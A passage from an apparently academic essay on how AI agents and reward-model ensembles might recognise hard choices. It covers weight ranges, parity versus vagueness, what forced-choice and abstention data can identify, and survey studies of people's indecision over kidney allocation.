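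Every member ranks a slightly cheaper Lisbon, at (8.2, 4), above the old Lisbon, but the same three members still rank Barcelona higher. Raz's small improvement test checks for this pattern. All five members rank a much better Lisbon, at (10, 6), above Barcelona, so the flag disappears. Barcelona still has better architecture, at 8.5 against 6, but no weight in the range makes that advantage large enough to give Barcelona the higher overall score.

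The result depends on how different the "slightly different weights" are. If the members' weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, they would all rank Barcelona first, and the agent would recommend it without flagging the choice. The members could instead include every weight strictly between 0 and 1. One city would then win unanimously only if it scored at least as high as the other on both objectives and higher on at least one. If it scored lower on either, a member with nearly all its weight on that objective would rank the other city higher. Unanimity over all weights is therefore the same as Pareto dominance, the relation that determines which options stay on a Pareto list.

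| Lisbon's scores | Weight 0.50 only | Weights 0.40 to 0.60 | All weights between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | Barcelona | Split | Split |
| (10, 6) | Lisbon | Lisbon | Split |
| (10, 9) | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |

Wang's method thus lies between the two standard ones. As the range widens from a single weight, disagreements can appear but never disappear, until only Pareto dominance settles a comparison. The method handles Wang's example of the Holocaust and the piece of cake, because any range that leaves out extreme weights on cake gives a unanimous answer. The example also shows how important it is to choose the range well, since only the range separates the method from the two that Wang rejects.

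### Robust optimisation and policy entropy

Wang argues that two existing tools for agents with uncertain weights cannot replace the ensemble. One is robust optimisation, which applies the Γ-maximin rule to a range of weights, choosing the option with the highest worst score. Lisbon's worst score in the table is 5.60 and Barcelona's is 5.80, so a robust optimiser books Barcelona. If Lisbon improves to (8.5, 4.1), its worst score rises to 5.86 and the optimiser switches to Lisbon, although the ensemble members with weights of 0.40 and 0.45 still favour Barcelona. In both cases, the optimiser computes the conflicting scores but reports only its choice.

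Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over its possible actions. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and for two actions it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has a probability of one half. Policy entropy can fail to flag a hard choice, because an agent that has learned to maximise a single score puts all its probability on the higher-scoring option, and so has zero entropy, however hard the choice is.

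Many agents instead choose at random, with better options more likely. In a common design, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. At a weight of 0.50, Barcelona scores 0.25 higher than Lisbon, so this agent picks Barcelona about 56 percent of the time, and the entropy of its choice is about 0.99 bits. The gap and the entropy are the same for two hotels that score (6.5, 6) and (6, 6), yet every member of the ensemble would choose the first hotel because it is cheaper and no worse in architecture.

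With two options and this design, entropy depends only on the gap between their scores, so flagging high-entropy choices is the same as flagging pairs whose scores fall within some margin. A margin on a single score cannot represent a choice that stays hard after several clear improvements to one option, so entropy cannot either.

### Even trade-offs

People are often indifferent between options that differ, such as a slightly cheaper hotel and a slightly prettier one. The ensemble almost never outputs such indifference. Let p be the difference between two options in price score and a the difference in architecture score. A member with weight w scores the options equally when wp + (1 − w)a = 0. If a member with a different weight v also scores them equally, subtracting one equation from the other gives (w − v)(p − a) = 0, so p = a. The first equation then gives p = a = 0. Two members with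 different weights can therefore both score the options equally only if the options tie on both objectives. For any other pair that a person finds equally good, the ensemble either splits or ranks one option above the other.

For example, the five members disagree about which of two hotels, at (6, 6) and (6.1, 5.9), is better, though none scores them more than 0.02 apart. A traveller would call this a toss-up and would not want a warning from the agent.

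Defenders can reply that exact equality across different objectives is rarer than it seems. Hájek and Rabinowicz count two things as equally good only if every permissible ordering ranks them equally, and they think many comparisons we take to be exact leave a little room for different permissible preferences. On their view, the two hotels are incommensurable to a trivial extent. This view is consistent, but an agent that followed it would flag a great many choices for trivial incommensurability.

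A practical answer is to run the small improvement test on the agent's own members. Because each member's weights add up to one, raising both scores of an option by 0.1 raises its total by 0.1 for every member. This ends the split between the hotels, whichever one is improved. Lisbon's scores would both have to rise by more than 1.1 before the member with a weight of 0.40 ranked it higher. An agent that flagged only the splits that survive a fixed small improvement would therefore flag the choice between the cities but not the one between the hotels. Its designers would have to choose the size of the improvement. The resulting "toss-ups" would also not be transitive, since each hotel in a long row could be a toss-up with the next while the first and last were far apart in value.

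The designers can also merge objectives that have a known exchange rate before building the ensemble. A euro saved on the flight is worth a euro saved on the hotel, so both belong in one price score. The members should differ only over trade-offs that reasonable people weigh differently. But suppose a traveller has one exact exchange rate between price and architecture, which puts her at a weight of 4.5/8.5. She is then indifferent between Lisbon and Barcelona, and any small improvement to either would settle her choice. The ensemble flags her choice, and still flags it after a small improvement, because the designers assigned her a range of weights that she does not have.

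### The source of the range

Hájek and Rabinowicz fit the details of their model to comparisons we already accept, rather than deriving them from first principles. When they ask how much each set of orderings should count, they look for numbers that produce those comparisons. An engineer could find the range of weights in the same way. Suppose a traveller clearly prefers Lisbon to Barcelona when Lisbon scores (8, 5.9), but cannot decide when it scores (8, 5.7). The two cities tie at a weight of about 0.394 in the first case and 0.412 in the second. If her judgments fit the model, all her reasonable weights lie above 0.394 and at least one lies below 0.412, so the lower end of her range is between those two values. Similar questions with Barcelona improved would locate the upper end.

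This procedure builds a detector of hard choices from the traveller's own reports of hard choices. It avoids circularity if the fitted range predicts her judgments about new pairs, which an experimenter could check. But she must be free to answer that she cannot decide. If she has to choose a city each time, her answers would also fit a single weight with some noise.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests another source. It models a person who judges automated decision rules by several priorities, each with authority for that person, and recommends eliciting those priorities directly. For the holiday program, this would mean asking how much price and architecture should each matter instead of inferring it from choices between cities. The model concerns how people want a rule to behave, so it would need adapting to single choices. People may also be no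 better at stating a range of weights than a single weight.

Even the right range of weights might not capture all the reasonable disagreement. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that people can also permissibly differ over how well an option does on a single criterion. With scores of (8, 5.9), Lisbon beats Barcelona at every weight from 0.40 to 0.60. But if a reasonable admirer of Gaudí scored Barcelona's architecture at 9.5 instead of 8.5, Barcelona would win at 0.40, by 7.30 to 6.74. Members that differ only in their weights would not represent this disagreement, or the view that the criteria interact, for example that a city's architecture matters little if the visitor cannot afford to stay more than a day. An engineer can add members with different scores or formulas, but must then justify those too.

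### The edge of the range

The range must have cutoffs, however the engineer finds it. If Lisbon scores (8, 5.8), the member with a weight of 0.40 rates Barcelona above Lisbon, 6.70 to 6.68, and the agent flags the choice. If Lisbon scores (8, 5.9), the same member rates Lisbon higher and the agent does not flag the choice. If the range started at 0.41, the agent would not flag the choice at 5.8 either. Nobody could defend 0.40 over 0.41, so whether the agent flags these cases depends on an arbitrary decision, much as a single weight does.

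Hájek and Rabinowicz allow the set of permissible orderings to be fuzzy. It can then have several acceptable boundaries, and a pair can be incommensurable on one but not on another. An agent could use a narrow range from 0.45 to 0.55 and a wide one from 0.40 to 0.60. The original choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard on both. With Lisbon at (8, 5.8), it is hard only on the wide range, and the agent could report a borderline case. Either range could still end in the wrong place, but that mistake would move a choice up or down only one grade and would no longer turn a plain recommendation into a hard choice.

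The agent could instead report the share of members on each side, which for the original choice is three to two for Barcelona. This would be more informative than a bare flag, but the share depends on how the engineer spaces the weights. If the weights are spaced evenly from 0.40 to 0.60, 65 percent favour Barcelona. The engineer might instead evenly space the number of architecture points that one price point is worth, which runs from two thirds to one and a half over the same range. The share for Barcelona is then 55 percent. Evenly spacing the number of price points that one architecture point is worth gives 73 percent. All three ensembles cover the same range of weights, and the traveller's values give no reason to prefer one spacing.

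Hájek and Rabinowicz anticipate part of this problem. They say that no two jurors should hold the same ranking unless that ranking deserves more weight, and they later give rankings more weight the more reasonable they are. An ensemble follows neither policy by default. Its five members produce only two different rankings of the two cities, and the number who hold each ranking depends on the spacing.

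Acting on a large share is riskier than reporting it. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example in which three jurors rank four options, labelled A to D here, from best to worst as follows.

| Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | A |
| B | A | D |
| A | D | C |
| D | C | B |

Two of the three jurors prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and two prefer D to C, yet all three prefer A to D. An agent that accepted any swap with two-thirds support could move from A to B to C to D and end with an option that every juror considers worse than A. A stricter threshold short of unanimity does not prevent this, because longer sequences can have larger majorities for each swap. With 101 options in the same pattern, 99 percent of the jurors support each swap. Hájek and Rabinowicz give this as a further reason for tying "better" to unanimity.

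The holiday program cannot produce this cycle because it has only two objectives and one weight that varies. For any pair of cities, the members who favour one of them all have weights on the same side of some cut-off. A majority of the five members therefore always agrees with the middle one, whose weight is 0.50, so majority rule is the same as scalarisation at that weight. If the weights are spread evenly over the whole range, requiring 90 percent support is the same as requiring unanimity over weights from 0.42 to 0.58. Lowering the threshold in such a case only narrows the range, and the new range also has sharp boundaries. Cycles become possible with three or more objectives, which agents that need this method usually have.

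Degrees of incommensurability have also drawn criticism in population ethics, the field Hájek and Rabinowicz designed them for. The two philosophers use "almost better" to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call the idea a step forward but argue that using it to avoid the conclusion has serious drawbacks. Their criticism concerns that use of the degrees, and an agent could still report a split of three to two.

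### The number of members

An ensemble with a few randomly drawn members will miss some hard choices. If 10 percent of the permissible weightings favour the less popular option, five independently drawn members will all favour the other option, and so miss the hard choice, with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With twenty members, the chance of a miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Reducing it below 5 percent takes 29 members, or 299 if only 1 percent of the weightings favour the less popular option.

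When the objectives are explicit and the limits on their weights are known, there is a complete answer, because the engineer does not have to draw members at random. With two objectives, as in the fruit example, the members at the two ends of the range are enough. With more objectives, the extreme members are at the corners of the region of permitted weights. If there are ten objectives and each weight can differ from one tenth by up to the same small amount, the region has 252 corners. Instead of checking them all, the program can use linear programming, a standard method, to find the weighting least favourable to an option and test whether the option still wins.

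This answer can't be used when the members are reward models learned from data, because their weights are implicit in millions of parameters and nobody knows where the ends of the range are. The engineer can only train more members to catch rare but reasonable disagreement, and under a unanimity rule this also produces more false flags. Suppose that on an easy choice each trained member independently has a 2 percent chance of ranking the options wrongly. An ensemble of five would then raise a false flag about 10 percent of the time, and an ensemble of twenty about 33 percent of the time.

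### Parity and the permissible orderings

Chang agrees with Wang that machines should recognise hard choices, but she would not accept a design that models them as gaps in a ranking or as vagueness. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, the relation between them always permits an agent to choose arbitrarily, for example by flipping a coin, but that it never does in a hard choice, where the options are on a par. A machine that treated a hard choice as incomparability could therefore wrongly treat a coin toss as permissible.

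Defenders of permissible orderings answer that their model does not reduce parity to incomparability. Rabinowicz developed it to account for Chang's parity as a form of comparability, and it treats incomparability separately. Two options are strictly incomparable when every permissible ordering leaves them unranked against each other. In the holiday example, every member ranks Lisbon against Barcelona, so a split among the members fits parity better than incomparability. An ensemble whose members each score every option cannot represent strict incomparability, because every member ranks every pair.

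The answer works less well against indeterminacy. Hájek and Rabinowicz concede that someone who thinks "better" is merely vague could use their model unchanged, by reading each ordering as one of Broome's sharpenings. The same five members, with the same split, would then represent indeterminacy. The split is a case of parity because a person may permissibly hold any of the weights, which is a fact about values that cannot be calculated from the members' scores.

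Rabinowicz also grants, in *Value relations revisited* (2012), that the model is vulnerable to several objections, and argues that a different interpretation of preference avoids them. Hájek and Rabinowicz cite that paper for the idea that preferring something means favouring it more, not being disposed to choose it. If that is right, reward models trained on people's choices learn from the wrong kind of evidence, since a person who favours neither city more still has to book one.

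Parity and vagueness both produce the small-improvement pattern, and the ensemble raises a flag in both cases because its members split over Lisbon and Barcelona. But if Chang is right about coins, an agent that cannot tell parity from vagueness does not know whether it may settle the choice at random.

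## Theorems on what comparison data can reveal about hard choices

In the holiday example, an engineer set the members' weights by hand. Reward models learn from people's choices instead, so an ensemble of them can flag hard choices correctly only if those choices contain some evidence of hardness. Suppose a travel company asks thousands of customers to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. Everyone must choose, and the company does not record who gave which answer. Half choose each city. With enough customers, the company can measure this split to any precision, but it still can't tell whether its customers are torn between the cities, divided over which is better, or answering at random.

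*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result and works out which further questions would help. It studies which quantities data can identify. A kind of data identifies a quantity if populations that differ in that quantity always produce different data in the long run. If it does not, collecting more data of the same kind cannot determine the quantity.

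### Three quantities behind one percentage

In the model, each person has a stable type, which includes lasting values and habits such as how the person reads the instructions. On any question, a person may prefer the first option (scored +1), prefer the second (−1) or give an indecision response (0). A person's answer may vary from one occasion to another, so each person has an average score m, between −1 and 1, and a probability a of giving an indecision response. Three quantities describe the population.

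- **μ**, the average of m across people, is the average direction of preference.
- **τ**, the variance of m across people, is persistent disagreement. It is zero if everyone has the same average score, however erratically each person answers.
- **α**, the average of a across people, is the share of indecision responses.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that an undecided person who has to choose tosses a fair coin. The toss adds nothing to the average score μ, so the share of people who choose the first option is (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. Anonymous forced choices therefore identify μ, but they identify neither τ nor α unless everyone chooses the same option.

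The proof also gives the exact range of values that remain possible. A person who is undecided with probability a gives a strict answer with probability 1 − a, so |m| is at most 1 − a. Averaging over people gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. That average equals μ² + τ, which gives τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Every combination within these limits can occur. If everyone has the same m and a, τ is zero. If each person always prefers the first option, always prefers the second, or is always undecided, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations produces every value in between.

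For example, if 70 percent of customers choose Lisbon over Barcelona, μ is 0.4. This could be because 70 percent always prefer Lisbon and 30 percent always prefer Barcelona. It could also be because every customer leans towards Lisbon and picks it seven times out of ten. Or 40 percent could prefer Lisbon while the other 60 percent are undecided and split evenly when forced to choose.

### The even split

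When the split is 50/50, μ is zero and the limits are at their loosest. Three very different populations fit the data equally well.

| Population | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50/50 | Answers match half the time | 50/50, nobody abstains |
| Firmly divided | 50/50 | Answers always match | 50/50, nobody abstains |
| Everyone undecided | 50/50 | Answers match half the time | Everyone abstains |

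The company should treat these populations differently. It can average out random answers, but a divided population needs separate recommendations for each group, and undecided customers may need a warning that the choice is hard. The company can't work out which treatment is right from the forced choices alone. For any test between two of these populations, the probability of error in one and the probability of error in the other add up to 1, so the test is no better than a coin toss. Forced choices about other cities don't help, because the model doesn't restrict how a person's answers to different questions are related.

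The fair coin is the most favourable assumption for forced choices. Suppose instead that 70 percent of undecided customers click on whichever city comes first. If Lisbon comes first, an entirely undecided population appears to prefer it. If nobody knows the size of this bias, the data do not even identify μ. Randomising the order could cancel a bias towards the first position, but not a bias towards the more familiar name.

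Forced choices can reveal more under stronger assumptions. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) give conditions on the options, the preferences and the sequence of questions under which finitely many choices reveal one person's preferences to any desired precision. Their experimenter knows that all the answers come from the same person, but an anonymous dataset lacks this information.

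Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use background facts about each rater, such as age. They assume that all raters share one reward function but differ in how reliably they choose the answer with the higher reward. Under further restrictions, forced choices identify both the rewards and the raters' reliability. But if younger customers firmly prefer Lisbon and older ones Barcelona, the model can fit these answers only by treating one group as so unreliable that it tends to pick the city with the lower reward. Liu and colleagues can also test whether two rewards are equal, but their model has no category for two options that are unequal even though neither is better.

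### Asking the same person twice

Putting the same forced choice to each person on two occasions identifies persistent disagreement, as follows.

1. Multiply each person's two scores. The product is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ.
2. If the two answers are independent apart from the person's type, the product averages m² for a person whose average score is m.
3. Averaging over everyone gives the average of m², which is μ² + τ.
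4. The forced choices already give μ. Subtracting μ² leaves τ.

An equivalent and more intuitive calculation compares how often two strangers disagree with how often people contradict themselves. The first rate exceeds the second by τ/2. If 70 percent of answers favour Lisbon, two strangers disagree 42 percent of the time. If customers contradict themselves 22 percent of the time, the difference is 0.20 and τ is 0.40.

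An undecided person who tosses a coin each time she faces the same choice contradicts herself half the time. The share of indecision responses in the same data can therefore be at most twice the rate of self-contradiction, or 44 percent. It could also be zero, because careless answers could explain all the contradictions.

This method separates disagreement among people from inconsistency within one person. If people disagree with each other but each is consistent, a company that wants to flag choices that are hard for a particular customer should flag nothing. Saravanan and colleagues note that high persistent disagreement could also come from stable differences in how people interpret the task, so it does not prove that their values differ.

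The calculation works only if the two answers are independent. If an undecided customer remembers her first pick and repeats it, she looks like someone with a firm preference. If every undecided customer did this, their answers would be identical to those of a population divided between firm preferences.

A changed answer is also weak evidence of a hard choice. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic choice and preferences* describes a consistent finding that people often choose differently when they face the same options many times, even when they get no feedback and so have no reason to experiment. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959, as quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Treating every inconsistency as a hard choice would probably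 make hard choices seem just as common.

### Allowing people to abstain

Suppose the company adds a button for customers who can't choose. Let α be the share of customers who press it, and μ the share who choose Lisbon minus the share who choose Barcelona. If 55 percent choose Lisbon, 15 percent choose Barcelona and 30 percent press the button, then μ is 0.4 and α is 0.3. Persistent disagreement could still be anything from 0 to 0.54. The company needs both the button and repeated questions to identify all three quantities.

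Offering the button twice provides more information. If the same 30 percent of customers are always undecided, 30 percent will press it both times, whereas only 9 percent will if every customer independently presses it with probability 0.3 each time. Saravanan and colleagues prove in an appendix that such data can also be used to determine whether people who abstain more tend to favour one option when they do choose.

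### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn these results into a rule with one threshold for α and another for τ. The developer should ask further questions or abstain if α is above its threshold, personalise if only τ is, and treat the disagreement as noise if neither is. Their guarantee gives a number of answers sufficient to apply this rule correctly to all Q questions with probability 1 − δ. This number depends on the margin Γ, the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. The table gives the numbers for 100 questions, a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, where ln(6Q/δ) is about 9.39.

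| Data needed for each question | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with abstention allowed | (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) | 1,879 |
| Pairs of answers from the same person | (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) | 30,057 |
| Anonymous forced choices | (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) | 120,227 |

This comes to about 182,000 answers per question, or 18 million for all 100. Measuring abstention takes by far the fewest answers because a developer can count abstentions directly, whereas τ is the difference between two estimates.

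These numbers are sufficient but much higher than necessary. The proof requires each estimate to be within half the margin, although any error smaller than the full margin leaves the estimate on the correct side of its threshold. Correcting this divides every number by four, to about 470, 7,500 and 30,000. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible answers and not on how much they vary. The pairs from the same person already contain forced choices, so identifying μ does not require a separate sample. By the same inequality, 185 answers would be enough for a developer who only wanted to estimate α for one question to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

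Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on 360 simulated questions, split equally among noisy, divided and undecided ones. Noisy questions had a τ and α of 0.02, divided ones had a τ of 0.35, and undecided ones had an α of 0.35. Both thresholds were 0.15. Each question had 512 forced choices, plus between 2 and 64 same-person pairs and as many answers with abstention allowed. With forced choices alone, accuracy stayed near chance. Adding only the pairs revealed the divided questions but not the undecided ones, and adding only the answers with abstention did the reverse. With both, the rule recovered all three kinds, though not perfectly. By a normal approximation, the rule would still mistake about one in seven noisy questions for divided ones even with 64 pairs.

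The test used simulated answers generated from the constructions in the proofs, with no people or reward model. It confirms the algebra, but it can't show that undecided people answer as if by tossing a fair coin or that they forget their first answers.

### What an abstention can hide

A customer who presses the button may find the cities equally good, find them incommensurable, know too little about Lisbon, or not want to answer. Researchers often merge these cases. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), for instance, lets people say they are undecided but records every such answer with the symbol for indifference. Ties are common enough to matter. In a laboratory experiment, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found at least one tie in 83 percent of the preferences it recovered for one group of subjects.

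In another part of the appendix, Saravanan and colleagues divide indecision responses into ties and incomparability. With a single button for both, the data identify only the total. If 30 percent of people abstain, they could all be reporting ties, all reporting incomparability, or any mixture of the two. A separate button for each identifies both shares, assuming people use the buttons as decision theorists would. But a traveller who finds two cities on a par, in Chang's sense, might press either one. Offering a single button twice does not separate ties from incomparability, because a tie can be as stable as a hard choice.

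### A small improvement as a further question

The company could use Raz's small improvement test, which does not depend on what customers mean when they press a button. It would ask each customer who abstained to choose between Barcelona and a slightly cheaper Lisbon, and between the cheaper Lisbon and Lisbon at its original price. If a customer prefers the cheaper Lisbon to the original but still can't choose between it and Barcelona, her first abstention was not a tie.

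The theorems of Saravanan and colleagues do not cover this inference, because they treat the questions as unrelated. The test links the questions by assuming transitivity. Other researchers also use links between choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give methods for identifying when a person's random choices could arise from each of the three causes in the title. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) assumes that everyone shares one ranking but that some people cannot distinguish options close together in it. Observing choices on three occasions then identifies how people randomise. But the model treats close options as "incomparable or indifferent", so it does not separate hard choices from ties.

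Noise makes the small improvement test much less decisive. Suppose that 55 percent of the customers who abstained do so again after the improvement. Some of them may be indifferent customers who overlooked a small saving. If 20 percent of the indifferent customers and 90 percent of the others abstain again, then half of the original abstentions were not ties. If 40 percent of the indifferent customers overlook the saving, that share falls to 30 percent. The company could estimate how often people overlook savings by using known ties, such as two descriptions of the same trip. It has no equivalent set of known hard choices, since the purpose of the test is to find them.

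A more serious problem is that people may make larger errors when they compare very different options. Suppose two travellers choose many times between the cities in the holiday example, with the same scores. Ana accepts every weight on price from 0.40 to 0.60 and uses one of them at random each time. Ben has a single weight of 0.50 but makes random errors. Ana chooses Lisbon 35 percent of the time, and suppose Ben's errors are just large enough that he does too. If Lisbon's price score then rises from 8 to 8.2, Ana chooses it 41 percent of the time, and so does Ben if his errors are normally distributed.

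Their answers differ when the choice is between the original Lisbon trip and the cheaper one. Ana always takes the cheaper trip, while Ben takes it only 56 percent of the time if his errors are as large as before. But two versions of one trip are easier to compare than two cities. If Ben makes large errors when comparing cities but almost none when comparing prices, he passes the small improvement test just as Ana does, even though he has a complete ranking, as the epistemic view of hard choices assumes.

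*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) studies comparisons whose difficulty varies from pair to pair. It derives conditions that a proposed ranking of difficulty must satisfy, based on how often people choose each option around a loop of pairs, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. It also extends the analysis to mixed populations. Such conditions can rule out some explanations based on errors, but applying them requires choices over several linked pairs.

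The experimenter could also give both travellers more time and information. This should reduce Ben's errors without narrowing Ana's range. But Wang argues that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. Ana might therefore settle on one weight during the extra time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that her choice had never been hard.

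### Ensembles trained on forced choices

These limits carry over to reward models. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparison data encode only the probability that one answer beats another in a given context. Developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a choice probability. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting this model amounts to searching for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the probabilities in the data.

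The members of an ensemble trained on anonymous forced choices therefore disagree just as often when the population is undecided as when it answers at random, if the choice shares are the same. If the ensemble flags 80 percent of the choices in the undecided population, it also flags 80 percent in the random one, where every flag is false. Adding members or changing the voting rule does not fix this. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer has the same limit if it learns from the same data.

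More data can even stop an ensemble from flagging a hard choice. Suppose again that 70 percent choose Lisbon because 40 percent prefer it and 60 percent are undecided. With enough data, every member scores Lisbon about 0.85 higher than Barcelona, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The ensemble then unanimously favors Lisbon, even though most people were undecided. If people's choices are split exactly 50/50, each member's scores for the two cities approach equality, and sampling error may keep the members in disagreement, as it would for an ordinary tie.

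If the dataset records who gave each answer, an engineer can train a separate ensemble member for each person or group. Splits between members would then track persistent disagreement, but they wouldn't show which choices are hard for any one person. Wang's ensemble avoids the limit when an engineer sets its weights directly.

An ensemble can learn about indecision only if at least some of its data comes from people who were free to abstain, preferably with small improvement questions afterwards. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers on a smaller calibration set and using ordinary forced choices as the main source of data. But their guarantees apply only to questions that people have answered. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so developers would also need a model that predicts indecision from the content of the options.

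## Studies of people who may say that they cannot choose

A calibration set of abstentions is useful only if people abstain from the same choices each time and an engineer can interpret their reasons. Wang doubts that engineers can interpret the reasons, arguing that respondents cannot reliably tell incommensurability from indifference. Much of the evidence on moral choices comes from surveys about donated kidneys.

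### Tossing a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues asked American volunteers online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The volunteers knew only each patient's age, number of young dependents and alcohol consumption. In the first of two studies, 60 people had to pick a patient on each of 15 questions. Another 62 people answered the same questions but could also choose to flip a coin.

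The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 percent. If people choose the coin only when the patients seem about equal, then discarding the coin answers, or counting each one as half a vote for each patient, should reproduce the forced group's results, but neither method did.

| Group and method | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Share for the less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
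| No coin offered | 751 | 149 | 17% |
| Coin answers discarded | 581 | 74 | 11% |
| Coin answers split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 23% |

McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods at the 1 percent level. Their test treats all answers as independent, but each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1 percent level implies.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have chosen a coin toss picked the less popular patient about 29 percent of the time when they had to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues assume that undecided people who must choose toss a fair coin, which would make that figure 50 percent. Many of these respondents were leaning towards one patient but still preferred to leave the decision to chance.

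Many people can be undecided on a question even when most would give the same answer if forced to choose. On one question, 54 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the same patient, yet 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did so. On another, the forced group split 42 to 18, but only 9 people chose the coin. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the size of the minority in the forced group and the number of coin answers is almost exactly zero. (For the first of the 15 questions, this uses a coin count of 26, which the totals require, instead of the printed 2.) Fifteen questions are too few to establish a general rule. Still, reward models trained on the forced answers would be more confident about the question that split 54 to 6 than the one that split 42 to 18, although people who could flip a coin were far less willing to decide the 54-to-6 question.

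Some people who choose to flip a coin are probably expressing a view about fairness. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker. Given the option, most would rather flip a coin. They may well think the lighter drinker has a slightly better claim, but object to letting a difference of one drink a week decide who gets a kidney. An agent that learned from these answers would flag the pair as hard even though the members of its ensemble could all rank the two patients the same way.

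### Five models of indecision

In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues showed each participant 40 random pairs of patients and tried to predict when each person would choose the coin. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 132 people in each group. They then set aside 26 members of the coin group who never used the coin, leaving 106.

Each of their five models represents a person with one utility function (a weighted sum of the patient's features) and one threshold. In the model, each of the three possible answers gets a score plus random error, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The last column of the table gives the median test result as the typical probability that a model assigned to a person's actual answer.

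| Model | When the person takes the coin | People it predicted best | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients' utilities are close | 29 | 43% |
| Max-δ | The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 | 41% |
| Min-U | Both utilities are low | 8 | 41% |
| Max-U | Both utilities are high | 22 | 44% |
| Dom | Neither patient is better on every feature by a set margin | 0 | 39% |

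Random guessing would give 33 percent. A small neural network was the best predictor for 30 people, but its median result was below random guessing because it overfitted the 20 training answers. A standard model without a threshold was best for 5 people, and guessing was best for one.

No single reason explains everyone's indecision. The success of Max-U suggests that some people choose to flip a coin when both patients seem deserving, regardless of how much the two differ. Max-δ is odder because it predicts a coin flip when one patient seems much more deserving than the other, and the researchers call its success surprising.

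Of the five models, Dom is the closest to an ensemble with a unanimity rule. With a margin of zero, it yields a preference only if every feature favours the same patient, which amounts to unanimity over all possible weights. Its poor results are evidence against an ensemble that wide, but not against Wang's proposal, which limits the members to slightly different weights. This is because none of the five assigned a person a range of weights.

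Min-δ is the margin rule from the first section. The survey was very unlikely to expose that rule's trouble with repeated improvements, because 40 random pairs will seldom include a patient and several improved versions of that patient, each compared with the same other patient. A better test would include such a series and fit both Min-δ and a restricted range of weights to the same people's answers.

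### How often people reverse their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people give the same answer on different days. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered 60 questions that required them to pick which patient should receive a kidney. Six of the questions, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

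The researchers analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. They measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50 percent. In the second study, average stability was at least 99 percent on each easy question and between 86 and 88 percent on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated question.

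In the second study, each repeated question appeared twice per session, or 20 times for someone who finished. A person who tossed a coin each time would have an average stability of about 59 percent, because one patient would usually be chosen more than ten times. That person would score below 70 percent about 88 percent of the time. Only eight or nine people scored below 70 percent on each controversial question, so most of those who changed their answers still favored one patient. Their answers could come from one set of weights with some noise, or from a range of reasonable weights.

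Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. On each controversial question, people took longer to give their less usual answer, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for their more usual one. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

Difficulty is a better candidate explanation for why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted score to each person's answers and found that people answered repeated questions more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial questions. But nobody reported finding a question difficult. The repeated questions were also used to fit the scores, so giving different answers to the same question pulled the two patients' scores together, which may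 account for some of the correlation. The researchers add that people could be indifferent between patients with similar scores and not always pick the same one.

They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Models trained on a fixed rule agreed on 89 percent, so imperfect fitting explains about half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

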